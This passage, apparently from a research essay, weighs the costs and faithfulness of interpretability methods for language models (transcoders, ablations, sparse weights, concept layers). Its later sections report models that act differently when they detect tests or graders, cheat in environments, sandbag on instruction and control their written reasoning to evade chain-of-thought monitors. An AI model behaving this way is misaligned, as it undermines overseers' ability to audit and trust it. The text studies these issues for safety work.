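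Attribution graphs avoid this drift by adding error terms, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that these make the match exact only on the one input they come from. Based on the replacement scores given earlier, the error terms also accounted for nearly 40% of the influence on the output with cross-layer transcoders, and 63% in one example with per-layer transcoders.

A replacement with no error could still misrepresent how the model computes its outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this in a small logical network whose real circuit is known. Suppose layer 1 computes a value, and layer 2 uses it to compute another. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write both results directly, so the graph shows one step where the model takes two. The outputs still match, and sparsity penalties can favour the shortcut because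 it needs fewer active features. Preliminary evidence suggests similar problems in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give very different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Replacing features with written descriptions

Paulo and Belrose also tried a much harsher substitution. If written descriptions capture what features do, someone who knows only the descriptions should be able to work out which features are active.

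A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of the 32,768 features in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia transcoder. Llama 3 8B then read each description along with a passage and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, then used the adjusted predictions in place of the real activations.

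The result was about as bad as replacing the MLP's output with zeros. The model did no better than an early version trained on 10 to 15% of the data.

The main problem was false alarms. Only 32 features are active on any token, but a predictor that correctly rejects 99% of the inactive ones would still turn on about 330 by mistake. Llama correctly rejected only about 80%, or roughly 6,500 false alarms. The adjustment removed many of these, but also many correct predictions.

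This helps explain why descriptions can do well on automated interpretability tests and still fail here. Those tests typically use equal numbers of active and inactive examples, so 80% accuracy looks respectable. Here, a predictor would have to reject 99.9% of inactive features to keep false alarms from outnumbering the features that are actually active. Llama 3 8B is weak by current standards, and newer models could probably write and apply more precise descriptions. But Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that a plausible description of a feature may capture very little of what the feature does.

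### Sufficiency and necessity under ablation

Ablation tests whether a particular circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, instead of testing a whole replacement. Yan and colleagues rely mostly on these tests of sufficiency and necessity to compare Sparse Weight Decomposition with transcoders.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that a model may have a backup for a part it uses. Removing that part then changes little, so researchers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

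They also describe how an edit can change the answer through a route the model wasn't using. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the answer, but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher looking for the "yes or no" direction might pick the diagonal between them, because it both tracks the concept and affects the output. Changing (1, 0) along this diagonal to match a "no" prompt gives (0, −1). The second number is now −1, which changes the answer even though the model normally gets its answer some other way.

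If researchers ablate part of an SAE's reconstruction and replace the original activation with the result, they also delete everything the SAE missed, so they can't tell which change had the effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the features to the original activation.

Sufficiency tests are especially easy to pass when an optimiser chooses what to remove. Suppose a model can't do some task, and four units contribute +4, −4, +3 and −3 to the right answer, for a total of 0. If the optimiser removes the two negative units, the remaining two contribute +7 and appear to be a circuit for a task the full model can't do.

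### The replication of weight-sparse circuits

Drori replicated the weight-sparse work as an Anthropic Fellow, and the results suggest that this concern arises in practice. Drori trained models on children's stories and used the pruning method of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues to find circuits for three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, choosing which of two people a pronoun refers to, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

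The main findings held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits showed what the full model was doing, and found four problems.

**Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for similar performance. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

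In the full model, the attention head in one pronoun circuit attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its only remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. It was easy to read, but it left out how the full model finds the name.

**Some nodes had different roles in the pruned and full models.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

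**Many circuits failed on new prompts.** In the two-person task, the model might have to continue "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The right rule is to match the first person's gender. But the two people always had opposite genders during pruning, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. If both people are men, this shortcut gives "her" instead of "him".

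Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to 0 when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so the model could not have been relying on the shortcut.

Layer normalisation, which rescales activations, may explain some of this. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation scales them back up, so a few nodes with a weak signal can have a large effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

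Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but stresses that the results provide little evidence about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. The results also don't directly measure how faithful OpenAI's published circuits are. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average values, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though the simple pronoun task would then have needed around 100 nodes. More generally, researchers who try only to make circuits smaller at a given loss will tend to favour misleading ones.

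### Random and adversarial ablation

Commenting on Drori's results, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed using that method's existing test, which removes random or adversarially chosen combinations of units instead of everything outside the circuit at once. In the example with four units, the "circuit" scores +7 with both negative units removed, +3 if the −4 unit stays, and 0 if both stay. Removing units that didn't matter wouldn't change the score, so these drops show that the circuit depends on removing the negative units.

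Random combinations of removals may miss the most damaging ones, so an adversarial search is a stricter test. But with enough freedom, the search can break even a faithful circuit by combining many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. The researcher's group therefore uses a single set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so the search can't fit the removals to the noise in each text.

The outcome also depends on how thorough the search is. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition, for example, broke down when the search ran longer. A circuit that passes has only held up under one search on one set of inputs. The test also doesn't check whether people describe the circuit correctly, so a robust circuit can still have the wrong label.

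### Predicting new behaviour

A correct explanation should also predict what happens in cases that nobody used to find it. These tests are most informative when rival explanations make different predictions. A few same-gender prompts were enough to expose the shortcut, which no number of Drori's opposite-gender prompts could have done, because both rules give the same answer when the genders differ.

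Some of the best results for both approaches come from this kind of test. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict that the full model would fail on long lists. Ameisen and colleagues' account of how a model adds 36 and 59 predicted which digit would change, but not always the new digit.

Even perfect predictions don't prove that an explanation has the right steps. Lange, one of the researchers behind the work on unfaithful cross-layer transcoders, gives multiplication as an example. One system could calculate 7 × 3 by adding 7 three times, and another could use the method taught in school. If both always get the right answer, testing them on new multiplication problems can't distinguish them. Researchers have to look for intermediate results, such as the 14 that repeated addition produces before reaching 21. For claims about mechanisms, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore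 ask for tests of alternative pathways as well as new inputs.

### What building structure in changes

When interpretability is added after training, an explanation can fail because the tool doesn't match the model or because people misunderstand the tool. Built-in structure removes the first problem. A weight-sparse model needs no error terms because the weights researchers study are the ones that produce its output. The active features in a ParityTransformer and the exact sum in Steerling are also what those models use to produce their output.

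The second problem remains. With Drori's sparse models, the mismatch came from pruning, which produced smaller models that worked differently from the originals. The readable explanations described these smaller models. Steerling's sum is exact even if its concepts are misnamed, so the objection to its concept loss is about whether the names are right.

Like Paulo and Belrose's experiment, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of single weights replaces part of the model with a written description. It is the closest equivalent for a model with built-in structure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could inspect every weight in OpenAI's sparse model directly, but most of the nonzero weights they sampled had no rule that passed the robust test.

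## What each approach costs

Most of the cost of building in interpretability comes during training, because developers have to train the model with the constraint in place. With retrofitting, more of the cost comes after training, since tools fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. With either approach, the model may need more computation every time it runs, and people still have to work out what the features or circuits mean. A single ratio such as "100 times more expensive" doesn't separate one-time costs from recurring ones.

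### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. If that ratio held at the frontier, 10²⁶ operations would train a sparse model about as capable as a dense one trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴. For comparison, training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations.

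AI chips multiply numbers fastest in solid blocks, which can be as large as 128 by 256 on recent Nvidia chips. A block of that size has 32,768 entries. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, each block contains about 33 of them. Almost no block is all zeros, so the chip can skip almost none of them.

The chip's other units run at about 6% of the speed, so if only arithmetic mattered, they should finish sooner once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they finish sooner only below about 1%. The time spent fetching scattered weights probably explains much of the difference.

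Computing an update for every weight also limits how much sparsity can speed up training. For each weight matrix, a training step does three multiplications of about the same size, and the one that computes the updates multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the other two took no time, a step would be at most three times faster than for a dense model with the same total number of entries. A sparse model needs many more entries than a dense one to reach the same loss, so this speedup would offset little of the extra computation.

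Better engineering could lower the estimate. Choosing the largest entries took a significant share of the time. Gao and colleagues found a much faster way to do it, but their training setup couldn't yet use most of the improvement. They also reached a similar final loss by making models sparse within the first few training steps, which avoids the long dense phase.

### Rebuilding the ParityTransformer's estimate

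Mack and colleagues' July 2026 estimate of 8 to 14 times combines two ratios: how many more tokens the model needs to match a dense model's loss, and how much longer each token takes to process.

| ParityTransformer | Tokens, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.2 |
| 1.3 billion, three levels | 6.7 (assumed) | 1.55 | 10.4 |
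| 205 million, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 205 million, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19.4 |

Mack and colleagues give their range for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but neither of the larger models reaches 14. Reaching about 14 requires a ratio from the smaller models, for example 6.7 × 2.06 = 13.8. The estimate for the large model they trained is about 8.

The token ratio fell from 9.4 to 6.7 as the models grew, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The dense 1.3-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for Steerling. The ratio could be quite different for a dense model trained on that many tokens per parameter.

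Developers need the extra tokens only once, for training, but they have to find them. A developer who would have trained a dense model on 15 trillion tokens would need 100 trillion, or would have to repeat a lot of text. The relative increase in time per token is smaller, but it probably applies whenever the model runs.

### Where Steerling's "fixed offset" lies

Steerling's concept module has 4% of the model's parameters. By the formula that Madsen and colleagues use, it adds about 1.8 billion operations per training token to a total of about 56 billion, or 3%. The module grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with the number of layers and the square of the width. If the library stays at about 33,700 concepts, the module's share of the parameters therefore falls from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone to less than 1% at frontier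 scale.

A small module could still make the whole model learn less efficiently. Madsen and colleagues say the module adds only a small, fixed offset. In their main analysis, this offset is a change in the exponents of the fitted scaling curves, but later they describe it as an offset on validation loss instead.

The difference matters because a worse exponent makes the interpretable model need proportionally more compute as scale increases. Suppose an ordinary model's loss is proportional to C^−0.060, where C is training compute, and an interpretable model's loss is proportional to C^−0.050. If the ordinary model gets 100 times more compute, the interpretable one needs 100^(0.060/0.050), or about 250, times more to keep up, so the ratio of its compute to the ordinary model's grows 2.5 times.

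The actual exponents were:

| Model | Best model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.53 | −0.060 |
| Next-token prediction, with concepts | 0.62 | −0.070 |
| Masked-token prediction | 0.63 | −0.053 |
| Masked-token prediction, with concepts | 0.69 | −0.072 |

Adding concepts improved the loss exponents. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest concept models having a library far too large for them, which raises their loss and makes the curve look steeper than it should. The improvement therefore may not mean that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. The same distortion could also hide a slightly worse exponent, so the results don't rule out a penalty that grows with scale.

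The other exponent describes how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. With 100 times more compute, the best size for a next-token model grows about 11-fold without concepts and 17-fold with them. The larger size could make the model more expensive to run after training. For masked-token models like Steerling, the difference concepts make is within the margin of error.

Madsen and colleagues don't give the difference in loss at equal compute, which would be the most useful figure, but they report that Steerling reached a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.61 predicted from the small concept models. On their fitted slope, closing that 0.11 gap would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and probably more, since the slope was too optimistic at Steerling's scale. The gap shows how much compute a small extrapolation error can represent, but it doesn't measure the concept layer's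 effect on loss, because the prediction was also for a model with concepts.

### Labelling the training text

Madsen and colleagues labeled 1.5 trillion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.4% of Steerling's training compute. Before that, they used a 24-billion-parameter model to tag 44 million sample chunks, which added about another 1% if each chunk took 400 tokens, including instructions and answers.

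Labelling takes less compute relative to training as models grow, because the labelling model can stay the same size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 200 billion parameters, labelling the training text would take about 0.1% as much compute as training. A developer can reuse the labels for any later model trained on the same text, but new text needs new labels.

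The measurable overhead of Steerling's concept layer, including labelling, is about 7% of the model's training compute. This excludes any increase in loss caused by the layer.

### Fitting tools to a finished model

The clearest figure for adding interpretability after training comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of more than 400 SAEs for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Making the set took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter model. The training figure leaves out the compute used to run a larger model whose predictions the 9-billion-parameter model learned from, so the share of the full total would be lower.

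The project also stored 20 pebibytes (about 22.5 petabytes) of activations. Activations take up far more space than text. For example, recording vectors of 5,000 numbers at three points in each of 60 layers, with two bytes per number, takes 1.8 megabytes per token, or 1.8 petabytes for a billion tokens. Researchers could instead recompute the activations whenever they need them, but they would have to run the model each time.

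For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest model it covers has. They don't report compute, so the 15% figure from 2024 is still the best guide to how much compute a comprehensive set of tools needs. That figure may not hold for much larger models. With the same number of features and amount of text, tools would need relatively less compute as models get wider, but wider models probably also need more features.

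Narrower retrofits take much less compute. Making OLMo-7B's attention sparse took 14 days of LoRA training, which would be 1.2 × 10²¹ operations even if the chip ran at full speed throughout. That is less than 2% of what Steerling took. Training the transcoder adapters for R1-Distill on 380 million tokens would take only about 10²⁰ operations, even with several passes through the model for each token.

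Sparse Weight Decomposition needs far less text than transcoders do, but its token counts don't include the compute used to solve for the sparse factors. Yan and colleagues suggest using the text-free version to analyse a model at many points during its training. Doing the same with transcoders would take a great deal of compute.

### What carries over to the next version

When a model is updated, developers can sometimes train its existing SAEs further or fit an adapter to the change instead of starting again. Adapters take little compute, but errors could accumulate over a long chain of them, so at some point it would be safer to fit new tools.

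Built-in designs also require work after pretraining. To keep using Steerling's concept losses in later training, Guide Labs had to label the new text too. A model with sparse weights would need its zero weights held at zero through every later stage of training. With any of these methods, someone has to check that the old descriptions still fit the model.

### The cost each time the model runs

Tools added after training don't increase the compute needed to answer users if researchers use them only offline. Running them on live traffic can add very little compute or a great deal, depending on how many tools there are and how wide they are.

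For a model with 27 billion parameters, 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers, a transcoder with 16,000 features has an encoder with 80 million parameters. Running it at a single layer adds about 0.3% to the model's computation. With 262,000 features, the encoder has 1.3 billion parameters. Running one of these at every layer takes 79 billion encoder parameters in total and adds about 2.9 times the model's own computation.

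Built-in methods add computation every time the model runs, whether or not anyone looks at the structure. Steerling needs about 3% more, and the larger ParityTransformer perhaps 22% more, if it slows down as much in use as in training. Weight-sparse models again need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

### The work of interpretation

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of their three worked examples, including the time to remove leftover nodes and test their descriptions. At that rate, one person would need about four years to cover a thousand behaviours.

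The original Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. A person who spent one minute describing each would need 250 working years, so developers would have to rely on language models to write most of the descriptions. The ParityTransformer's features and Steerling's unknown concepts also need descriptions.

### When would repeated retrofits cost more?

Suppose a developer trains an ordinary model with 10²⁶ operations and then releases several versions of it. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

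- All the versions come from the same pretraining run.
- A comprehensive set of tools costs 15% of pretraining for each version, and a narrow set costs 1%. The 1% is only a guess based on the cheaper methods.
- Built-in designs have the same overhead at the frontier as in the small models.
- The concept layer doesn't make the loss worse.
- Later versions of a built-in model need no new tools, and interpretation costs the same for every method.

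Retrofitting N model versions with comprehensive tools takes 0.15N × 10²⁶ operations. A built-in design that needs R times as much training compute adds (R − 1) × 10²⁶ operations. The two amounts are equal when N = (R − 1)/0.15.

| Built-in design | Extra training compute | Break-even, comprehensive tools | Break-even, narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer | 0.07 × 10²⁶ | Less than 1 version | 7 versions |
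| ParityTransformer, 8.2 times | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 48 | 720 |
| ParityTransformer, 14 times | 13 × 10²⁶ | 87 | 1,300 |
| Weight-sparse, 100 times | 99 × 10²⁶ | 660 | 9,900 |

On these assumptions, a concept layer takes less compute than a single comprehensive retrofit, but the assumption about its loss is the weakest. Comprehensive tools for five versions would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the concept layer would lose its advantage if the model needed about 68% more compute to match an ordinary one, and Steerling missed its predicted loss by more than that.

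For the other designs, retrofitting is cheaper for any realistic number of versions. If each refit cost only a fifth as much as the first fit, the ParityTransformer's break-even point would move from 48 versions to more than 230. The developer also incurs the built-in overhead again with each new pretraining run, so the break-even point applies to the number of versions that come from a single run, which may be small.

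Serving costs can change the answer. Suppose the developer releases five versions and spends another 5 × 10²⁶ operations answering users, and that the ratios from the 27-billion-parameter example still apply:

| Approach | Before use (× 10²⁶) | Extra cost of serving (× 10²⁶) | Total (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive retrofit, offline only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, with one narrow transcoder running live | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.77 |
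| The same, with wide transcoders running live at every layer | 0.75 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| Concept layer | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| ParityTransformer, 8.2 times | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Weight-sparse, 100 times | 99 | 495 | 594 |

These totals are not directly comparable, because the concept layer gives mostly topic labels at the end of the computation, while wide transcoders describe the MLP at every layer. A developer who wanted that much detail on every answer would use less compute with a ParityTransformer than with retrofitted transcoders. But monitoring a 1% sample of traffic with the wide transcoders would add only 0.15 × 10²⁶, and the retrofit would use more compute than the ParityTransformer only if the transcoders ran on more than about half of traffic.

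## What developers do now, and why

In their published work, frontier developers rely on interpretability methods applied after training. There is no public sign that any of them has pretrained a frontier model with an interpretability constraint. Anthropic's SoLU experiment reached 50 billion parameters in 2022, but that was a research model. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is publicly available, but it is far from the frontier. Developers disclose little about their architectures, so one may have tried this without announcing it.

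Developers differ more in how much they look inside their finished models. Anthropic uses evidence from a model's internals when it audits the model before release, while OpenAI depends mostly on what its models do and write. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now works on narrower problems.

### What Anthropic examines before a release

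Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on "white-box" analyses, which use the model's activations as well as its text. In one of them, Anthropic monitored activations across many transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic also trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic fitted the SAE to a snapshot from post-training, so if training continued afterward, the SAE describes a slightly older model than the one people use.

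A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they want to study to describe an activation vector in words, and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. Suppose a vector records that the text is French and that the user is a nurse. A description that mentions only French would allow only a partial reconstruction, so training favours one that mentions both.

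This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on in all three Claude models tested. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, which matters because a description can help rebuild a vector without explaining how the model uses it.

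### When the model knows it is a test

Test awareness is one of the best reasons to look inside a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of an environment that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Someone who reads only the model's text won't notice the problem if the model doesn't write that thought down.

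Anthropic tries to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by examining the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect test awareness to a particular choice the model made.

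| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose 12 of 1,000 transcripts show misconduct, with 2 of them among the 430 where the model recognised the test and 10 among the other 570. The overall rate would be 1.2%, but the rate without test awareness would be 1.8%, so the audit would understate the problem.

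The error could also go the other way. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a scenario as artificial, for instance because it thought blackmail was the intended solution to a puzzle. Comparing the two groups of transcripts wouldn't settle the matter, because models probably recognise the stranger scenarios more often. A better test would suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the same scenarios again.

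Internal analysis can also find faults in training. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 showed hidden awareness of a grader in about 24% of training episodes in some coding environments, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised the system card. The model almost never mentioned the grader in its text. This awareness affected how it presented its work, but not the code. A developer who finds this during training can still change the environment.

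Evidence that interpretability affects release decisions is much harder to find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the level to low because of disclosures about incidents that had already happened.

The system cards for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 have white-box sections, so these analyses are now a regular part of Anthropic's process. But no clear public case exists of such an analysis stopping or delaying a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model is low, but thinks Anthropic's marginal judgements about risk are "a function of vibes". If he is right, even Anthropic would find it hard to say how much weight it gave the white-box evidence.

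### OpenAI reads what the model writes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) draws its alignment evidence from the model's behaviour and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI also runs a monitor on all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, which it says takes significant compute.

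Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, which is a big advantage over activations. In 2025, OpenAI called monitoring this reasoning immediately useful but warned that relying on it completely was "a brittle strategy". Astra's card includes some worrying test results. OpenAI asked models to control their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered a history question correctly.

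Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform secretly on tests, it sometimes evaded monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needs, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it respected restrictions better than Sol in most tests. But OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Monitoring activations is one alternative under investigation. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, OpenAI will have a much stronger reason to invest in interpretability tools, and retrofits will be the quickest to deploy.

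OpenAI tries to keep the reasoning informative by not grading the chain of thought directly during training, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to produce it whatever it is doing. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training involved such grading. Avoiding this grading is perhaps the closest thing to an interpretability constraint in the training of a frontier model, though it limits what developers reward after pretraining and doesn't change the model's structure. This practice did not stop Astra's control over its reasoning from growing during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

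### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared classifiers built on SAE features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe did better, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

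The result makes sense because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect and can use everything in the activations. An SAE learns its features without task labels and loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. But SAEs have the least to offer when researchers already know what they are looking for, as they did here. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal something else in the model's activations, such as a representation that it is being tested.

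Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team now judges progress by measurable results.

The team still released more SAEs in the same month, as part of Gemma Scope 2, and some of the same people worked on both projects. Google DeepMind presents the tools as a way for researchers to study jailbreaks, refusals and whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The team therefore reduced its research on improving SAEs but gave outsiders more of them to work with.

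### The case for changing pretraining

Guide Labs draws a much stronger conclusion from the weaknesses of SAEs. Its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), compares analyzing finished models to "reading tea leaves" in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay he revised in March 2026. He cites feature attribution methods, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. When researchers randomized the weights in the last layer of an image classifier, 15 of these methods still produced plausible pictures. He also cites the largely random SAEs that scored about as well as trained ones.

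Adebayo argues that better tools won't solve this. Like Madsen and colleagues, he blames ordinary training for not encouraging the structure the tools are designed to find. A model might represent one concept in several ways, and the tools can't show which one matters.

The random-weight results are a good reason to distrust explanations that merely look plausible. They are weaker evidence against methods that correctly predict the effects of changing a finished model, as some of the circuit experiments did. The argument also applies to built-in designs more than Adebayo acknowledges, since people have to check a concept layer's labels with the same kinds of experiments.

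OpenAI is more cautious about its own work on sparse weights, which it calls "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to the analysis of ordinary models. Its announcement describes two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to find more efficient ways of training models to be interpretable, which might be easier to use in production. The other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. So even the frontier developer that has done the most public work on sparse pretraining sees pretraining dense models and interpreting them afterwards as a possible path.

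### Why retrofits are the easier choice

If an interpretability method added after training fails, the developer loses only the work that went into it. When SAEs gave disappointing results, Google DeepMind could lower their priority without changing Gemini. If it had built a sparse dictionary into Gemini's pretraining and the results had been just as disappointing, every product that used the model would still have had the constraint.

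The risk of a spoiled run can matter more than the compute overhead. A concept layer adds about 7% to training compute, if it doesn't make the loss worse. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that it spoils the run and the developer has to start again, the expected extra compute rises to about 18% of an ordinary run, slightly more than a comprehensive set of retrofitted tools for one version would need. Restarting would also set the developer back months in a competitive market. Tests on small models reduce the risk, but Steerling's concepts began to overlap only in the last third of its pretraining, which a short test could have missed.

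Many more people can also work on retrofits. Draye and colleagues could make OLMo-7B's attention sparse because its weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models. A built-in design needs the cooperation of whoever pays for pretraining. The evidence is therefore uneven, because hundreds of researchers can find the strengths and faults of SAEs, but very few can afford to test an interpretable architecture at a useful scale.

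Outsiders have much less access to closed models than developers do, whichever approach the developer takes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It found stated awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that it could infer little about the model's alignment from the low rates of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, well before a model is finished. Without such access, an interpretable structure inside a closed model would mainly benefit its developer.

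Frequent releases make retrofitting harder. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were 39 and 69 days. A team that needed three weeks to refit its tools and check the labels would use about half of the shorter gap before it could begin an audit.

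A structure that survives updates would avoid some of that work. Frequent releases would make it more worthwhile, provided the versions share a pretraining run. But frequent releases also leave developers less time to test an unfamiliar architecture before committing to it. On balance, they probably favour retrofits that take little work to update, such as probes and adapters.

### What could change the balance

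Some customers need to know where an answer came from. Adebayo mentions hiring, medicine and legal discovery as areas where people already use AI and expect accountability. Steerling's explanations could be useful there, but topic labels don't answer customers' most likely question. A rejected job applicant, for example, wants to know whether a career break counted against her, and a "recruitment" concept would be active either way. Customers in these areas can also buy a more capable model and require it to cite documents, which people can check without examining its activations.

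Regulation could create demand for interpretability, but it would have to be quite specific to favour built-in designs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It doesn't require the explanation to come from the model's internal computation, so developers may be able to comply with documentation and tests. A rule requiring developers to show that an explanation predicts what the model does would be more demanding, but methods added after training could meet it too.

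Debugging is the most convincing commercial reason for interpretability work, because the developer benefits directly. If tools that read a model's internals detect reasoning about its grader, engineers can repair the training environment before they use more compute on it. So far, tools added after training provide nearly all of this benefit for frontier models. To compete with them, a built-in design would have to reveal faults that probes and activation descriptions miss, or reveal faults early enough to save part of a large training run. TopK language models may have an advantage here because their features can remain identifiable across checkpoints, but nobody has demonstrated this advantage on a large model.

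### Does sparsity for efficiency help?

Developers already use some sparse architectures because they save compute. If these also made models easier to read, interpretability would come almost free.

The most common design is the mixture of experts, which replaces an MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The others don't run, so a researcher knows they contributed nothing to that token at that layer.

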